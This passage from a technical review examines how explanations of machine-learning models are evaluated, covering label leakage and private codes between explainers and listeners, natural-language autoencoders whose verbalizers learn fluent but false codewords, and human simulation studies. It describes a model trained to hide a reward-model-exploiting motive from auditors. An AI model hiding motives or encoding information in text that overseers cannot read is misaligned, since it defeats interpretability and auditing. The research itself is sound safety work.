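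LAS also cannot detect a private code. T5 learns from the explainer's own messages, so if the explainer always sends "film" for positive, T5 learns that "film" means positive, and the item counts as leaking just as it would if the message were "the answer is positive". If the code never fails, there are no non-leaking items and LAS is undefined. People would notice the difference between the two messages. The three researchers answered 600 items themselves. T5 recovered the output from the explanation alone in 386 of these, and the researchers failed to do so in 45 of the 386. Some of the 45 may involve regularities that T5 had learned and people hadn't, but ordinary human error could also explain them. Disagreement in the other direction was more common. People could recover the output from 87 of the 214 explanations that T5 classed as non-leaking.

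### Codes hidden in the choice of features

An explainer that only picks out parts of the input can still leak the output, because the choice of which features to show can reveal it even when the features themselves are uninformative. Sun and colleagues assume otherwise in a footnote, where they contrast free-text explanations, which might leak the output, with their own, which "do not contain additional information".

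Jethani and colleagues demonstrated this with L2X, a method that trains a selector (an explainer that picks features) together with a predictor. The predictor had to recognise handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels, but the selector could show it only one pixel per image. It named the right digit 96.0 percent of the time. A single pixel's value doesn't contain enough information to identify a digit that accurately. The selector, which sees the whole image, had recognised the digit itself and picked a pixel whose position stood for it. The 784 possible positions were more than enough to represent ten digits.

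This result follows from the training objective. Jethani and colleagues prove that the best possible solution never shows more than one feature if the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as labels, and the objective penalizes every feature shown. Encoding the label in the choice of a single feature incurs a smaller penalty than showing evidence that needs two.

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) had identified part of the problem two years earlier. It describes the selector and predictor as players in a cooperative game, and points out that typically nothing controls the information left outside the selection. It adds an adversary that looks for useful information in the unselected text. A selector that sends "film" and leaves out "excellent" would do badly against this adversary.

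Jethani and colleagues instead change how the listener learns. Their evaluator, EVAL-X, works as follows:

1. Take a training item and its label. To test explanations of an existing classifier, use the classifier's output as the label.
2. Toss a fair coin for each feature. If it comes up tails, replace the feature with a mask, a symbol that means "hidden".
3. Adjust the evaluator's weights to raise the probability it gives to the label when it sees the remaining features.
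4. Repeat with new items and new tosses until the evaluator stops improving, then freeze it.
5. Show it only the features that the explainer selected, and record how often it gives the right label.

In symbols, the weights $\eta$ maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\,[\log q_\eta(y \mid m(x, r))]$$

where $r$ is the list of coin tosses, $m(x, r)$ is the input with the losing features masked, and $q_\eta$ is the probability that the evaluator gives to the label $y$.

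The coin flips don't depend on the image, so the masks used in training carry no information about the label, and the evaluator can't learn a code from them. The evaluator also learns to classify fragments, whereas a frozen model has been trained only on whole inputs. An earlier procedure called ROAR (remove and retrain) also solves the problem of unfamiliar fragments, by training a new model on inputs that the explainer has masked. But those masks depend on the input, and Jethani and colleagues object that the new model can learn the code from them.

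With EVAL-X as the listener, accuracy on L2X's single pixels fell from 96.0 to 11.4 percent, about chance for ten digits. These figures measure accuracy in predicting the true digit, because the selector and predictor were doing the classification themselves. Jethani and colleagues also built REAL-X, whose predictor learns from random subsets as EVAL-X does. REAL-X's accuracy fell only from 93.8 to 86.7 percent.

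They then compared four methods on chest X-rays, half of which showed an enlarged heart. L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0 percent with its partner to 54.0 percent with EVAL-X, close to chance. Two radiologists ranked the methods' selections for 50 of the X-rays by whether each showed enough to make the diagnosis. REAL-X's average rank was 1.08, and the others' ranged from 2.29 to 3.57. The radiologists and EVAL-X both put REAL-X first. They ranked the other three in opposite orders, but EVAL-X's scores for these differed by only 2.3 points on 300 images, well within sampling error.

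EVAL-X can be a weak listener, because it has to handle an enormous number of possible subsets. Jethani and colleagues checked this on artificial data with 11 features, where they could train a separate model for each of the 2,048 subsets. EVAL-X scored at most 0.027 lower than the separate models, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfection 1. That is reassuring for 11 features, but if a fair coin decides whether each word of a 200-word review stays visible in training, about 100 words remain and practically never fewer than 60. EVAL-X would therefore get practically no training on three-word messages, or on single pixels out of 784. The figure of 11.4 percent is probably about right anyway, because one background pixel carries little information. For short text messages, though, it would be better to vary the number of visible words in training and to run the control with readable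 messages.

*Don't be fooled* (2023) describes the reverse problem, in which a selection scores higher than it should. The cause may be leakage, or the evaluator may be more accurate when it has fewer features. In the paper's experiments, the evaluator's errors were smaller than the excess, which points to leakage. The methods that leaked all explain a particular class. So even explainers that were never trained with a listener can give away the classifier's output if they start from it.

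### Objections to EVAL-X and its successors

Hsia and colleagues found a simple way to score well on EVAL-X. For each film review, they used only the classifier's output to select the ten words in the review that were most typical of reviews with that label. EVAL-X was right on 83.7 percent of these selections, compared with 92.5 percent for the classifier itself, and with 100 words the difference almost disappeared. They also showed that anyone with access to the evaluator can search the review for a word that makes the evaluator give the desired answer.

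They conclude that EVAL-X fails at its purpose, because by their definition an explanation built from the output alone encodes the output. The first trick isn't much of an objection to a test of shared meaning. The words most typical of positive reviews are words like "excellent", which a reader of English would also understand, so EVAL-X is right to pass them. But its score doesn't measure faithfulness here, and neither would a human reader's. The second trick is more worrying for a transfer test, because developers who can query the held-out listener can tune the explainer to it, after which the listener is no longer held out.

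*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives a more general account of what goes wrong. It calls an explanation encoding if knowing which features the explainer chose gives you information about the label beyond what the values of those features provide. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) similarly defines label leakage as a change in the probability of a label once you know which selector made the selection.

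Puli and colleagues give an example with three features, $a$, $b$ and $c$, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The label equals $a$ when $c$ is 1 and $b$ when $c$ is 0, in each case with probability 0.9. The explainer shows $a$ when $c$ is 1 and $b$ when $c$ is 0, and never shows $c$. A partner that knows this rule will be right 90 percent of the time, the highest accuracy possible.

When an ideal EVAL-X receives only the value $a = 1$, it has no information about whether $a$ matters in this case, so it gives the label 1 a probability of $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.7$. It still predicts 1, and because the explainer shows $a$ only when $a$ matters, that prediction is right 90 percent of the time, so accuracy doesn't drop. The average log-probability is −0.44, which is better than for an explainer that always shows the same feature (−0.61 for $a$ or $b$, −0.69 for $c$), even though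 the user never learns that $c$ decides which feature matters.

Checking the unselected features doesn't help in this case. When $a$ matters, the unselected features are $b$ and $c$, which carry no information about the label without $a$, so a test like ROAR gives this explainer the best possible score. An adversary reading the unselected features would find nothing either.

Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the highest possible EVAL-X score is never encoding. The guarantee fails when a limit on length puts that score out of reach, as it does here and in most practical settings. They therefore measure the encoding directly, as the information that the choice of features gives about the label once the values are known:

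$$\phi = \mathbb{E}_{(v,a)}\, I(E_v;\, y \mid x_v = a)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, $E_v$ indicates whether the explainer chose the set of features $v$, and $a$ now stands for the values of those features. The measure is zero exactly when the explanation isn't encoding. In the example it is about 0.15 bits. Puli and colleagues' evaluation score, STRIPE-X, builds on this measure, and they prove that it ranks every non-encoding explanation above every encoding one. They used STRIPE-X to find encoding in explanations that large language models had produced for the sentiment of film reviews.

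Two other methods try to prevent a code from forming. *Hide&Seek* (2026) replaces hidden features with values drawn from the data, so that the predictor receives what looks like a complete input, with no visible pattern of masks. It found no leakage in its experiments, but notes that the theoretical guarantee would be stronger if the replacement values also fitted the visible features. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) fits a separate nearest-neighbour model, which answers by looking up similar known cases, for every explanation of every item. Each model receives only one explanation, so it cannot learn a code from many of them.

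### Which items, and how many

The sample should include many items that the classifier gets wrong. Suppose a classifier is right 90 percent of the time and the listener can see the input. A listener who ignores the explanations and solves every problem correctly will match the classifier on 90 percent of a random sample, but on only 50 percent of a sample in which half the items are classifier errors. It's best to report the scores on the two halves separately, because the listener's overall score on ordinary data is a weighted average of them, with weights in this example of 0.9 for the items the classifier gets right and 0.1 for its errors.

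The classifier's errors also reveal explainers that justify an answer the classifier didn't give. Hase and colleagues point out that if the true answer is A and the classifier predicts B, an explanation in favour of A will look more like what a person would write, even though it misrepresents the classifier. It will mislead a listener trying to predict the classifier's output, which will lower the score.

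Some of the supposed errors may not be errors. When the three researchers tried to give the correct answers themselves, they agreed with the dataset on about 70 percent of the SNLI items and 72 percent of the common-sense questions. Having people check the labels of these supposed errors first would be sensible.

The items should also leave room for explanations to improve listeners' guesses. In Hase and colleagues' study, one explainer tended to leak the output on items where the output was already easy to guess from the input, so its explanations could add little.

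The number of items you need depends on how often the explanation changes whether the listener is right. If it turns a wrong answer into a right one on $b$ of the $N$ items, and a right answer into a wrong one on $c$, then the gain is $(b - c)/N$ and its 95 percent margin is about

$$\frac{1.96}{N}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b - c)^2}{N}}$$

When Hase and colleagues acted as the listeners themselves, the explanation helped on 105 of the 600 items and hurt on 57, a gain of 8 points with a margin of error of about 4. They had balanced the sample by how T5 did on the items, so this doesn't estimate the gain on ordinary items. If explanations make a difference as often in a new study, 200 items would give a margin of about 7 points. An 80 percent chance of detecting a true gain of 5 points would require about 840 items. A transfer gap as large as the one on SNLI can be detected with far fewer items.

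It's better to recruit many human readers than to collect more answers from two. A machine listener that trains on the messages should be trained several times. In Hase and colleagues' study, one explainer's LAS on the common-sense questions was −1.31, 0.32 and 6.33 in three runs with different random seeds. More test items would have done little to narrow that spread.

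## Replacing the reader of a natural-language autoencoder

In 2026 a researcher ran the test missing from Treviso and Martins's study, giving an explainer's messages to a machine other than the one it was trained with. The explainer came from a natural-language autoencoder (NLA), a pair of language models trained together. The first describes another model's internal state in text, and the second rebuilds that state from the text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed NLAs at Anthropic and described them in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026).

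The listener in an NLA recovers an activation rather than a classifier's output. An activation is the list of numbers a network computes at one layer while processing a token (a word or part of a word). A perfect reconstruction would show that the text carried everything in that list, but not which parts of the list affected the model's answer. NLAs matter here because their training has the same weakness as the explanation game.

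### How an NLA learns

The model under study, called the target model, stays fixed. The researchers run it on ordinary text, record its activations at one layer, and scale each to length 1. The explainer, called the activation verbalizer, is a copy of the target model. It is prompted to explain a vector, and the activation $h$ replaces one token of the prompt. The verbalizer then writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens.

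The listener, called the activation reconstructor, is another copy of the target model, cut off at the layer the activation came from. It reads $z$ and outputs an estimate of $h$, written $AR(z)$. The loss is the average squared distance between the two, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report it as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - AR(z)\rVert^2, \qquad \mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

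Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always outputs the average has an FVE of 0, and a perfect one has an FVE of 1.

A fresh copy of the target model hasn't been trained to take an activation in place of a word, so it writes nonsense when given one. Training therefore begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists the four or five features that a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce this summary from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. Opus isn't given the activations, so its summaries are guesses based on the text. The warm start usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

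The second stage is reinforcement learning. For the NLAs that Anthropic released for other companies' open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and descriptions with lower reconstruction error get a higher reward. Training then makes the better descriptions more likely. At the same time, the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions to predict the activations more accurately. The NLAs in the study reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

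A penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting into unreadable text. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, describe it as a KL penalty towards the verbalizer that came out of the warm start. The KL divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(z \mid h)}{\pi_0(z \mid h)}\right]$$

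where $\pi$ is the probability that the current verbalizer gives to a description and $\pi_0$ is the probability that the warm-started one gives to it. A description that has become 100 times more likely contributes $\log 100$, or 4.6. Garbled text is extremely unlikely under $\pi_0$, so it is expensive. A false statement in good English can be cheap. If the warm-started verbalizer can't tell from an activation whether a story involves a compass or a mirror, it gives the two words similar probabilities, and the penalty hardly favours the true one.

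### Checking the wording with the same partner

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their reconstruction error also permits a private code. In some early runs without the warm start, the text degenerated into gibberish while the FVE went up. They expect the current method would eventually do the same with enough optimization, although they haven't seen it happen.

To look for hidden encoding, they altered the explanations and measured how much the FVE fell. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French caused only small drops, which did not grow over training. Summarizing them in two or three sentences, or removing their contradictions, reduced the FVE substantially. Both changes also remove information, so these larger drops are little help in determining whether the explanations contain a code.

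Another experiment tested how the reconstructor interprets particular words. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet about a carrot thief, and the verbalizer's explanation suggested that Claude planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two reconstructions to Claude's activation. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes, though the intervention worked only about half the time. If "rabbit" had been a codeword for something unrelated, the edit probably wouldn't have led Claude to use these rhymes.

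All of these checks keep the original reconstructor, which limits what rewording can detect. A paraphrase breaks a code that depends on exact wording, such as one in which "begins" and "starts" signal different things, but not a code made of false statements. If the verbalizer writes "mirror" to signal a compass, the paraphrase and the French translation will still mention a mirror.

### False statements that the partner relies on

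Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, a single-author preprint, looks for codes of this kind. The method changes one claim at a time. Let $\tilde{r}$ be the similarity between the reconstruction and the true activation, rescaled so that 0 is the level for mismatched activations and 1 is perfect. If $z_{\neg c}$ is the explanation with only claim $c$ changed to a false alternative, the grounding of the claim is

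$$\Delta\tilde{r}(c) = \tilde{r}(z) - \tilde{r}(z_{\neg c})$$

A claim counts as grounded if this drop exceeds a threshold, such as 0.05. Grounding measures whether the reconstructor depends on the claim, not whether the claim is true. A claim can therefore be grounded and false, which Dingeto treats as the sign of a possible code.

Finding such claims requires knowing exactly what is true. Dingeto therefore built a synthetic setting in which a program writes each story by filling five slots in a template: a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. A small eight-layer target model learned from 120,000 of these stories. The recorded activation comes from between the third and fourth slots. Since the model reads from left to right, the activation can't contain the activity or the ending.

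In one story Mia is in a forest with a compass, and later she juggles and finds a bead. The verbalizer's description scored 0.94, but only one of its five details was right:

| Slot | In the story | In the explanation | Drop in score when the word changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
| Activity | juggle | paint | 0.14 |
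| Ending | bead | shell | 0.00 |

The reconstructor depended on three false words and hardly at all on the true one. It depended most on "paint", which filled a slot the activation holds no information about, so the reconstructor must have used the word to infer something else about the activation.

Dingeto ran the standard training five times, three on the stories and two on a second scenario about a marketplace. The pair developed codes in all five runs. In the affected slots, the share of grounded claims exceeded the share of true claims by 0.30 to 0.80.

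These pairs are much smaller than Anthropic's, and they learned by rejection sampling, in which the verbalizer writes several candidates and trains on the ones that reconstruct best. Dingeto's account of the synthetic runs doesn't mention a KL penalty. These results show that training on reconstruction can produce a code in fluent English even after a warm start, but they don't show how often Anthropic's full procedure does so.

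### Swapping in a new reconstructor

A grounded but false word may still be part of a convention that other readers share. To test this, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never been exposed to the pair's outputs. In the slots with codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while true claims remained grounded.

The new reconstructor still responded to changes in true words, so it could turn descriptions into activations. If it were simply a weaker reader, those changes should have stopped affecting it, as changes to false words did. It lacked the pair's special use of the false words. The true claims in the pair's own explanations thus serve as the control messages.

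The control isn't perfect, because Dingeto gives no separate figure for how well the true claims held up in the standard runs, and the true claims were most common in the slot that the activation retained best. A reader that was weak only on poorly retained details might show a similar pattern.

Dingeto's proposed remedy provides a better control. It trains the target model itself, together with simple predictors that keep chosen facts readable from its activations. New verbalizers for these models stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and none of the five runs produced codes. Swapping the reconstructor in these pairs changed the score by only about 0.003, compared with 0.17 to 0.38 in the standard pairs. A new reconstructor could evidently read truthful descriptions about as well as the verbalizer's original partner.

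A further test used a new reconstructor trained on a separate set of paraphrases, which had different sentence patterns and slot order and shared only the slot words with the pair's training descriptions. Across three seeds, the results were within about 0.05 of the earlier ones. The test checks whether the true claims had survived only because both readers had learned the same template, such as one in which the third noun is always the object. It shows that the new reconstructor can still use "compass" in an unfamiliar sentence, but not "mirror" as a sign for something else.

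Dingeto also trained a pair on Pythia-160M, a small language model pretrained on real text. With an ordinary version of the model, 48 percent of the words the verbalizer stated were grounded at a threshold of 0.02, but only 6 percent were true. That resembles the synthetic result. But Dingeto reports no reconstructor swap for this pair, so it's unclear whether another reader could have used the same false words.

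### Missing details in a released verbalizer

The pair that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, has a different problem. Its explanations scored 0.84 on web text, but Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims in them one at a time and found that only 2.1 percent were grounded at a threshold of 0.05 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.9 percent).

The measured rate of grounding is a lower bound, because the method misses much of what is in the activation. In a control with a topic known to be there, it recovered the topic only 28 percent of the time. The measurement also depends on careful editing. One model that Dingeto tried as an editor often rewrote more than the claim in question, which made grounding look about seven times as common.

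The reconstructor hardly depended on individual details. A code like the one in the stories would have produced the opposite result, with many specific claims that were false but grounded. Dingeto's explanation is that most of the details are not in the activation. A probe, a simple model trained to read one kind of fact directly from activations, recovered specific facts about 6 percent of the time after correction for chance, and the general subject about 18 percent of the time.

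Altering the explanations also suggested that the score comes from their general meaning. Paraphrasing them kept 89 percent of the score, and hiding function words such as "the" and "of" kept 85 percent, but hiding the content words kept only 4 percent. The reconstructor seems to rely on the subject and style of the text, which many words convey, so no single detail matters much. Dingeto didn't swap the reconstructor here either. A test that changes one claim at a time could miss a code spread thinly over many words.

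### True accounts against close rivals

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, reached a similar result with a released pair for the same Qwen model. The pair's own reconstructor turned each candidate explanation into an activation, and the test selected the candidate whose activation was closest to the real one. It selected the original explanation in all 320 comparisons with explanations of activations from other conversations.

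The original did much worse against rivals that differed from it in a single claim, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark". It won 60.2 percent of these comparisons, where chance is 50. With only 35 conversations, the 95 percent interval ran from 47 to 73 percent.

This happened because the reconstructor was far more sensitive to a change of wording than to a false detail. The original reconstruction was already about 22 degrees from the true activation. A rival explanation that changed one claim increased that error by 0.06 degrees on average, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees.

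The lineup resembles Dingeto's test of changing one claim, but it checks only whether the score falls, not by how much. The listener is still the verbalizer's partner, so the result doesn't measure transfer. Denamganaï argues that a private code can't explain the failure, because paraphrases by an outside model typically lose only 2.1 percent of the distance to another conversation's explanation. For about 5 percent of the paraphrases, the loss is more than a quarter of that distance. This is good evidence against a code in the exact wording, but not against the "mirror" kind.

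The lineup also depends on the original explanation being true. Lek and colleagues found that 92.6 percent of the claims by Anthropic's released Qwen verbalizer were unsupported or contradicted by the source text. Many of the rivals may therefore have replaced one false claim with another, and there is no reason to expect the first to give a better reconstruction. The 60.2 percent probably measures how little one detail affects the reconstruction.

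### Useful to a stranger and mostly false

Lek and colleagues gave the explanations to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a language model from outside the autoencoder pair. Using only the explanation, it had to identify properties of the source text, such as its topic or tense, pick the true continuation from ten passages, and predict whether the target model would answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification. The last task is close to forward simulation.

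They trained new NLAs for three open models, using both the standard method and their own variant, Flow-NLA. The first two scores in the table are percentages of correct answers, and the third is an average F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. The final column is the percentage of claims that the source text contradicted or did not support.

| Target model | Training | Text properties | Continuation | Behaviour | Claims without support |
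|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 79.7 | 97.6 | 74.9 | 83.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3 | 96.6 | 72.9 | 71.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Standard | 84.2 | 96.2 | 82.4 | 77.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8 | 96.2 | 84.8 | 60.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Standard | 77.5 | 96.0 | 73.6 | 81.3 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4 | 95.4 | 69.6 | 72.8 |

A model that never trained with the verbalizer can use its explanations, so they are not written in a purely private code. Yet most of their claims have no support in the source text. Some of these claims may be guesses about what comes next, which can't be confirmed from the source. Others are wrong. For example, the Qwen verbalizer offered several invented names for a singer whose real name appears in the source.

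Under standard training, usefulness and false detail increased together. Lek and colleagues compared each explanation with the explanation of a closely related text that has a different answer, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", to check that the reader was learning more than the general topic. After the warm start, the reader typically gave the correct answer about two or three times as much probability with the right explanation as with the wrong one. Within a few hundred training steps, this ratio rose to between 3 and 11. An index of unsupported claims and writing defects rose with the FVE over the same training, with correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90 for the three models.

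Flow-NLA addresses a gap in what the standard reward can detect. If the reconstruction must have length 1, the smallest possible expected error for an explanation $z$ is

$$2 - 2\,\lVert \mu(z) \rVert$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the average of the activations that $z$ could describe. Suppose that an activation points north, south, east or west with equal probability. An explanation that rules out north and south is informative, but the average of east and west is still zero, so the smallest possible error stays at 2 and the explanation earns nothing.

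Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and has it use the explanation to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies halfway between north and east, an explanation that rules out north is enough to identify east, so it earns a reward. In the experiments, this kept the explanations about as useful as before and reduced the share of unsupported claims by 8 to 17 points, though most claims were still unsupported for every model.

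Lek and colleagues cite a study of initialization that bears on how false the text can become before reconstruction suffers. The researchers trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, one with Claude's ordinary summaries as the warm start and the other with summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. After the warm start, the second NLA had an FVE of 0.33, against 0.61 for the first. By the end of reinforcement learning, the two had nearly the same FVE, 0.68 and 0.70. A judge model rated only 0.7 percent of the second verbalizer's claims as plausible descriptions of the text, compared with 7.6 percent for the first, down from 21 percent before reinforcement learning.

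A private code is one possible reason false text reconstructs so well. A simpler one is that even the false summaries usually quoted the snippet's last word correctly, and that part of the explanation carries much of the information. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of Claude's summaries reached an FVE of 0.67. Swapping the two NLAs' reconstructors would help decide between these possibilities, but the study doesn't report doing this.

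### Auditors as readers

The most practical test of an NLA with an outside reader is an auditing game. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. It exploited the known errors of reward models, which score answers during training, and concealed this. The motive produced odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. An auditor, another language model, had to find the motive behind the habits. It could question the Haiku model and read the NLA's explanations, but it had not been trained with the verbalizer.

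According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors without access to the model's training data succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 percent of the time without one, even when they had other tools for inspecting the model. The auditors were still unreliable with an NLA, but the difference shows that they got information from the explanations that they could rarely find otherwise.

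More training doesn't always make the explanations more useful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran five tests of whether the explanations contained information known to be in the activations. Scores improved over training, although on one test the verbalizer for Opus 4.6 rose only from 83 to 86 percent. In the auditing game, mentions of the hidden motive peaked sharply about halfway through training and then fell, for reasons the researchers don't understand. When they retrained verbalizers from several stages of training to answer questions about activations, the one that had received only the warm start sometimes did better than those that had gone through reinforcement learning.

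## What people could predict in simulation experiments

In the experiments on NLAs, the outside readers were other models. Researchers have run similar experiments on people since at least 2018, but mostly with explainers that never had a partner, so they measured simulation gains rather than transfer gaps. Most of the gains in the older studies are too small to distinguish from zero, though a few for image classifiers are large. Three experiments from 2026 give a better idea of when explanations help.

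### Five methods on film reviews and incomes

In 2020, Hase and Bansal compared people's predictions before and after they saw explanations. Thirty-two undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics predicted the outputs of two small neural networks. One network labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and was right 81 percent of the time. The other used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and was right 83 percent of the time.

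Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation. LIME gives weights to a few features. Anchor finds words or values that almost guarantee the same output whenever they are present. The Decision Boundary method shows a series of small edits that ends in a different output. The Prototype method is itself a classifier. It labels an input by comparing it with stored examples and shows the user the most similar one. The Composite method combines the other four.

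In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the classifier's outputs, predicted its outputs on new inputs, studied the same examples with explanations, and made their predictions again. The counterfactual test also had one round without explanations and one with them. The classifier was wrong on half of the items in the forward test, and half of the edits in the counterfactual test changed its output. Participants therefore couldn't do well just by solving the task themselves or by assuming that an edit made no difference.

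The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95 percent margins. Each dataset column combines both tests, and each test column combines both datasets.

| | Film reviews | Incomes | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
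| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only two of the 20 changes are statistically significant, those for LIME on incomes (p = 0.014) and for Prototype in the counterfactual test (p = 0.032). Hase and Bansal describe these as the clear improvements, but with 20 comparisons you would expect about one such result even if no explanation had any effect. Neither would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. The margins of error are wide because each combination of method and dataset had only about four people.

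*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) objects to the fixed order of this design. Everyone first made predictions without explanations, so practice could have raised the later scores. That might account for part of the two significant gains, but it can't explain why the other gains were so small. In the forward test, four of the five methods changed accuracy by less than 3 points, so practice probably didn't help much.

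Participants also rated explanations from 1 to 7 on whether they showed why the system made its predictions. These ratings did not reliably predict how useful the explanations were. In the counterfactual test on film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 points, and the range for incomes was almost the same. Ratings and accuracy could still be modestly related, since these ranges include gains of about 5 points per step on the scale, which would be large. But Composite explanations were among the highest rated on both datasets, and on incomes they improved accuracy by only 0.3 points.

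One of the failures shows how an accurate explanation can fail to help. The classifier had labelled a review positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the condition for that output. Participants then had to predict the classifier's output after "bittersweet" was changed to "teary". Anchor's rule covers only sentences that contain "bittersweet", so it did not apply to the new one.

### Hotel reviews that participants could edit

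Some of Hase and Bansal's participants found it hard to remember what they had learned from the examples. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, tried to make learning easier. They recruited 173 online workers to study two classifiers that separate genuine hotel reviews from fake ones: a logistic regression, which is a kind of linear model, and BERT, a pretrained language model. People can tell the two kinds of review apart only about 60 percent of the time, compared with almost 90 percent for the classifiers, so participants had few ideas of their own to rely on.

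In a 90-minute session, participants worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews, with one test review after every two training reviews. For each one, they guessed the classifier's output, then spent up to three minutes editing the review to make the classifier less confident in that output. They weren't allowed to change what the review said about the stay. They could see the classifier's response to every edit, and tried an average of 7.5 edits per review. They saw explanations only on the training reviews, after guessing.

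For BERT, one group saw words highlighted by LIME, and another saw words highlighted by integrated gradients, a method that adds up the output's sensitivity to each word between a reference input and the real one. Two other groups saw explanations from a "student", a linear model trained to imitate BERT that agreed with it on 88 percent of reviews. Both groups saw the student's word weights as highlights, and one also saw a list of the 20 words that counted most towards each label.

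| Classifier | Explanation | Outputs predicted correctly | Drop in confidence, test reviews | Outputs changed, test reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | None | 53.1% | 5.9 | 15.0% |
| Logistic regression | Its own weights | 54.5% | 8.9 | 16.0% |
| BERT | None | 57.1% | 9.2 | 12.4% |
| BERT | LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 | 7.7% |
| BERT | Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 | 13.6% |
| BERT | Student's weights | 60.5% | 14.9 | 21.3% |
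| BERT | Student's weights and word list | 55.7% | 23.6 | 31.6% |

No explanation clearly improved people's predictions. Even the logistic regression's own weights, a completely faithful explanation of a model reputed to be easy to understand, gave an estimated gain of only 2.3 points (95 percent interval −2.1 to 6.7). The measure may understate what participants learned, because it averages their guesses over the whole session, including those made before they saw any explanations.

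Participants who had been shown the student's weights and word list changed BERT's output on 31.6 percent of the test reviews by editing them, even though the list was no longer on the screen. The estimated improvement over having no explanation was 18.7 points (10.8 to 26.6). But the same people were no better than the control group at predicting BERT's output.

The evidence that the logistic regression's weights helped with editing is weaker. Arora and colleagues call the extra 3-point drop in confidence significant at the 5 percent level, but in their regression results the interval runs from −0.2 to 6.0 and they mark the drop as significant only at 10 percent.

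A linear model shows why someone might be able to change an output without being able to predict it. Its score for a review is

$$s = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$$

where $x_i$ measures how prominent word $i$ is in the review, $w_i$ is the word's weight and $b$ is a constant. The model answers "fake" if $s$ is positive. To predict the answer you need to know whether the whole sum is positive, which depends on a hundred or more words. To push the score down, you only need to find one word with a large positive weight and delete it. Arora and colleagues make the same argument in words, and recommend editing as a finer measure of understanding.

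It's a good argument, but editing measures something narrower than general understanding of the classifier. A participant who has memorised a few words that make BERT predict "genuine" can insert them into any review without knowing why BERT classified it as fake.

### Classifiers of images

The oldest of these experiments involved a model that answers questions about pictures. In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) gave each of 280 online workers a single question, such as "Is it raining?", and 100 pictures. Some workers predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer from 1,000 possibilities. They trained on the first 50 pictures and were tested on the other 50.

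Workers who were shown the model's actual behaviour after each guess during training predicted its successes and failures 13 percentage points better than workers without feedback, who scored 63 percent. Feedback also raised accuracy in predicting the model's exact answers from 21 to 51 percent. The model's answers followed patterns that people could learn, such as usually answering "no" to the question about rain whatever the picture showed.

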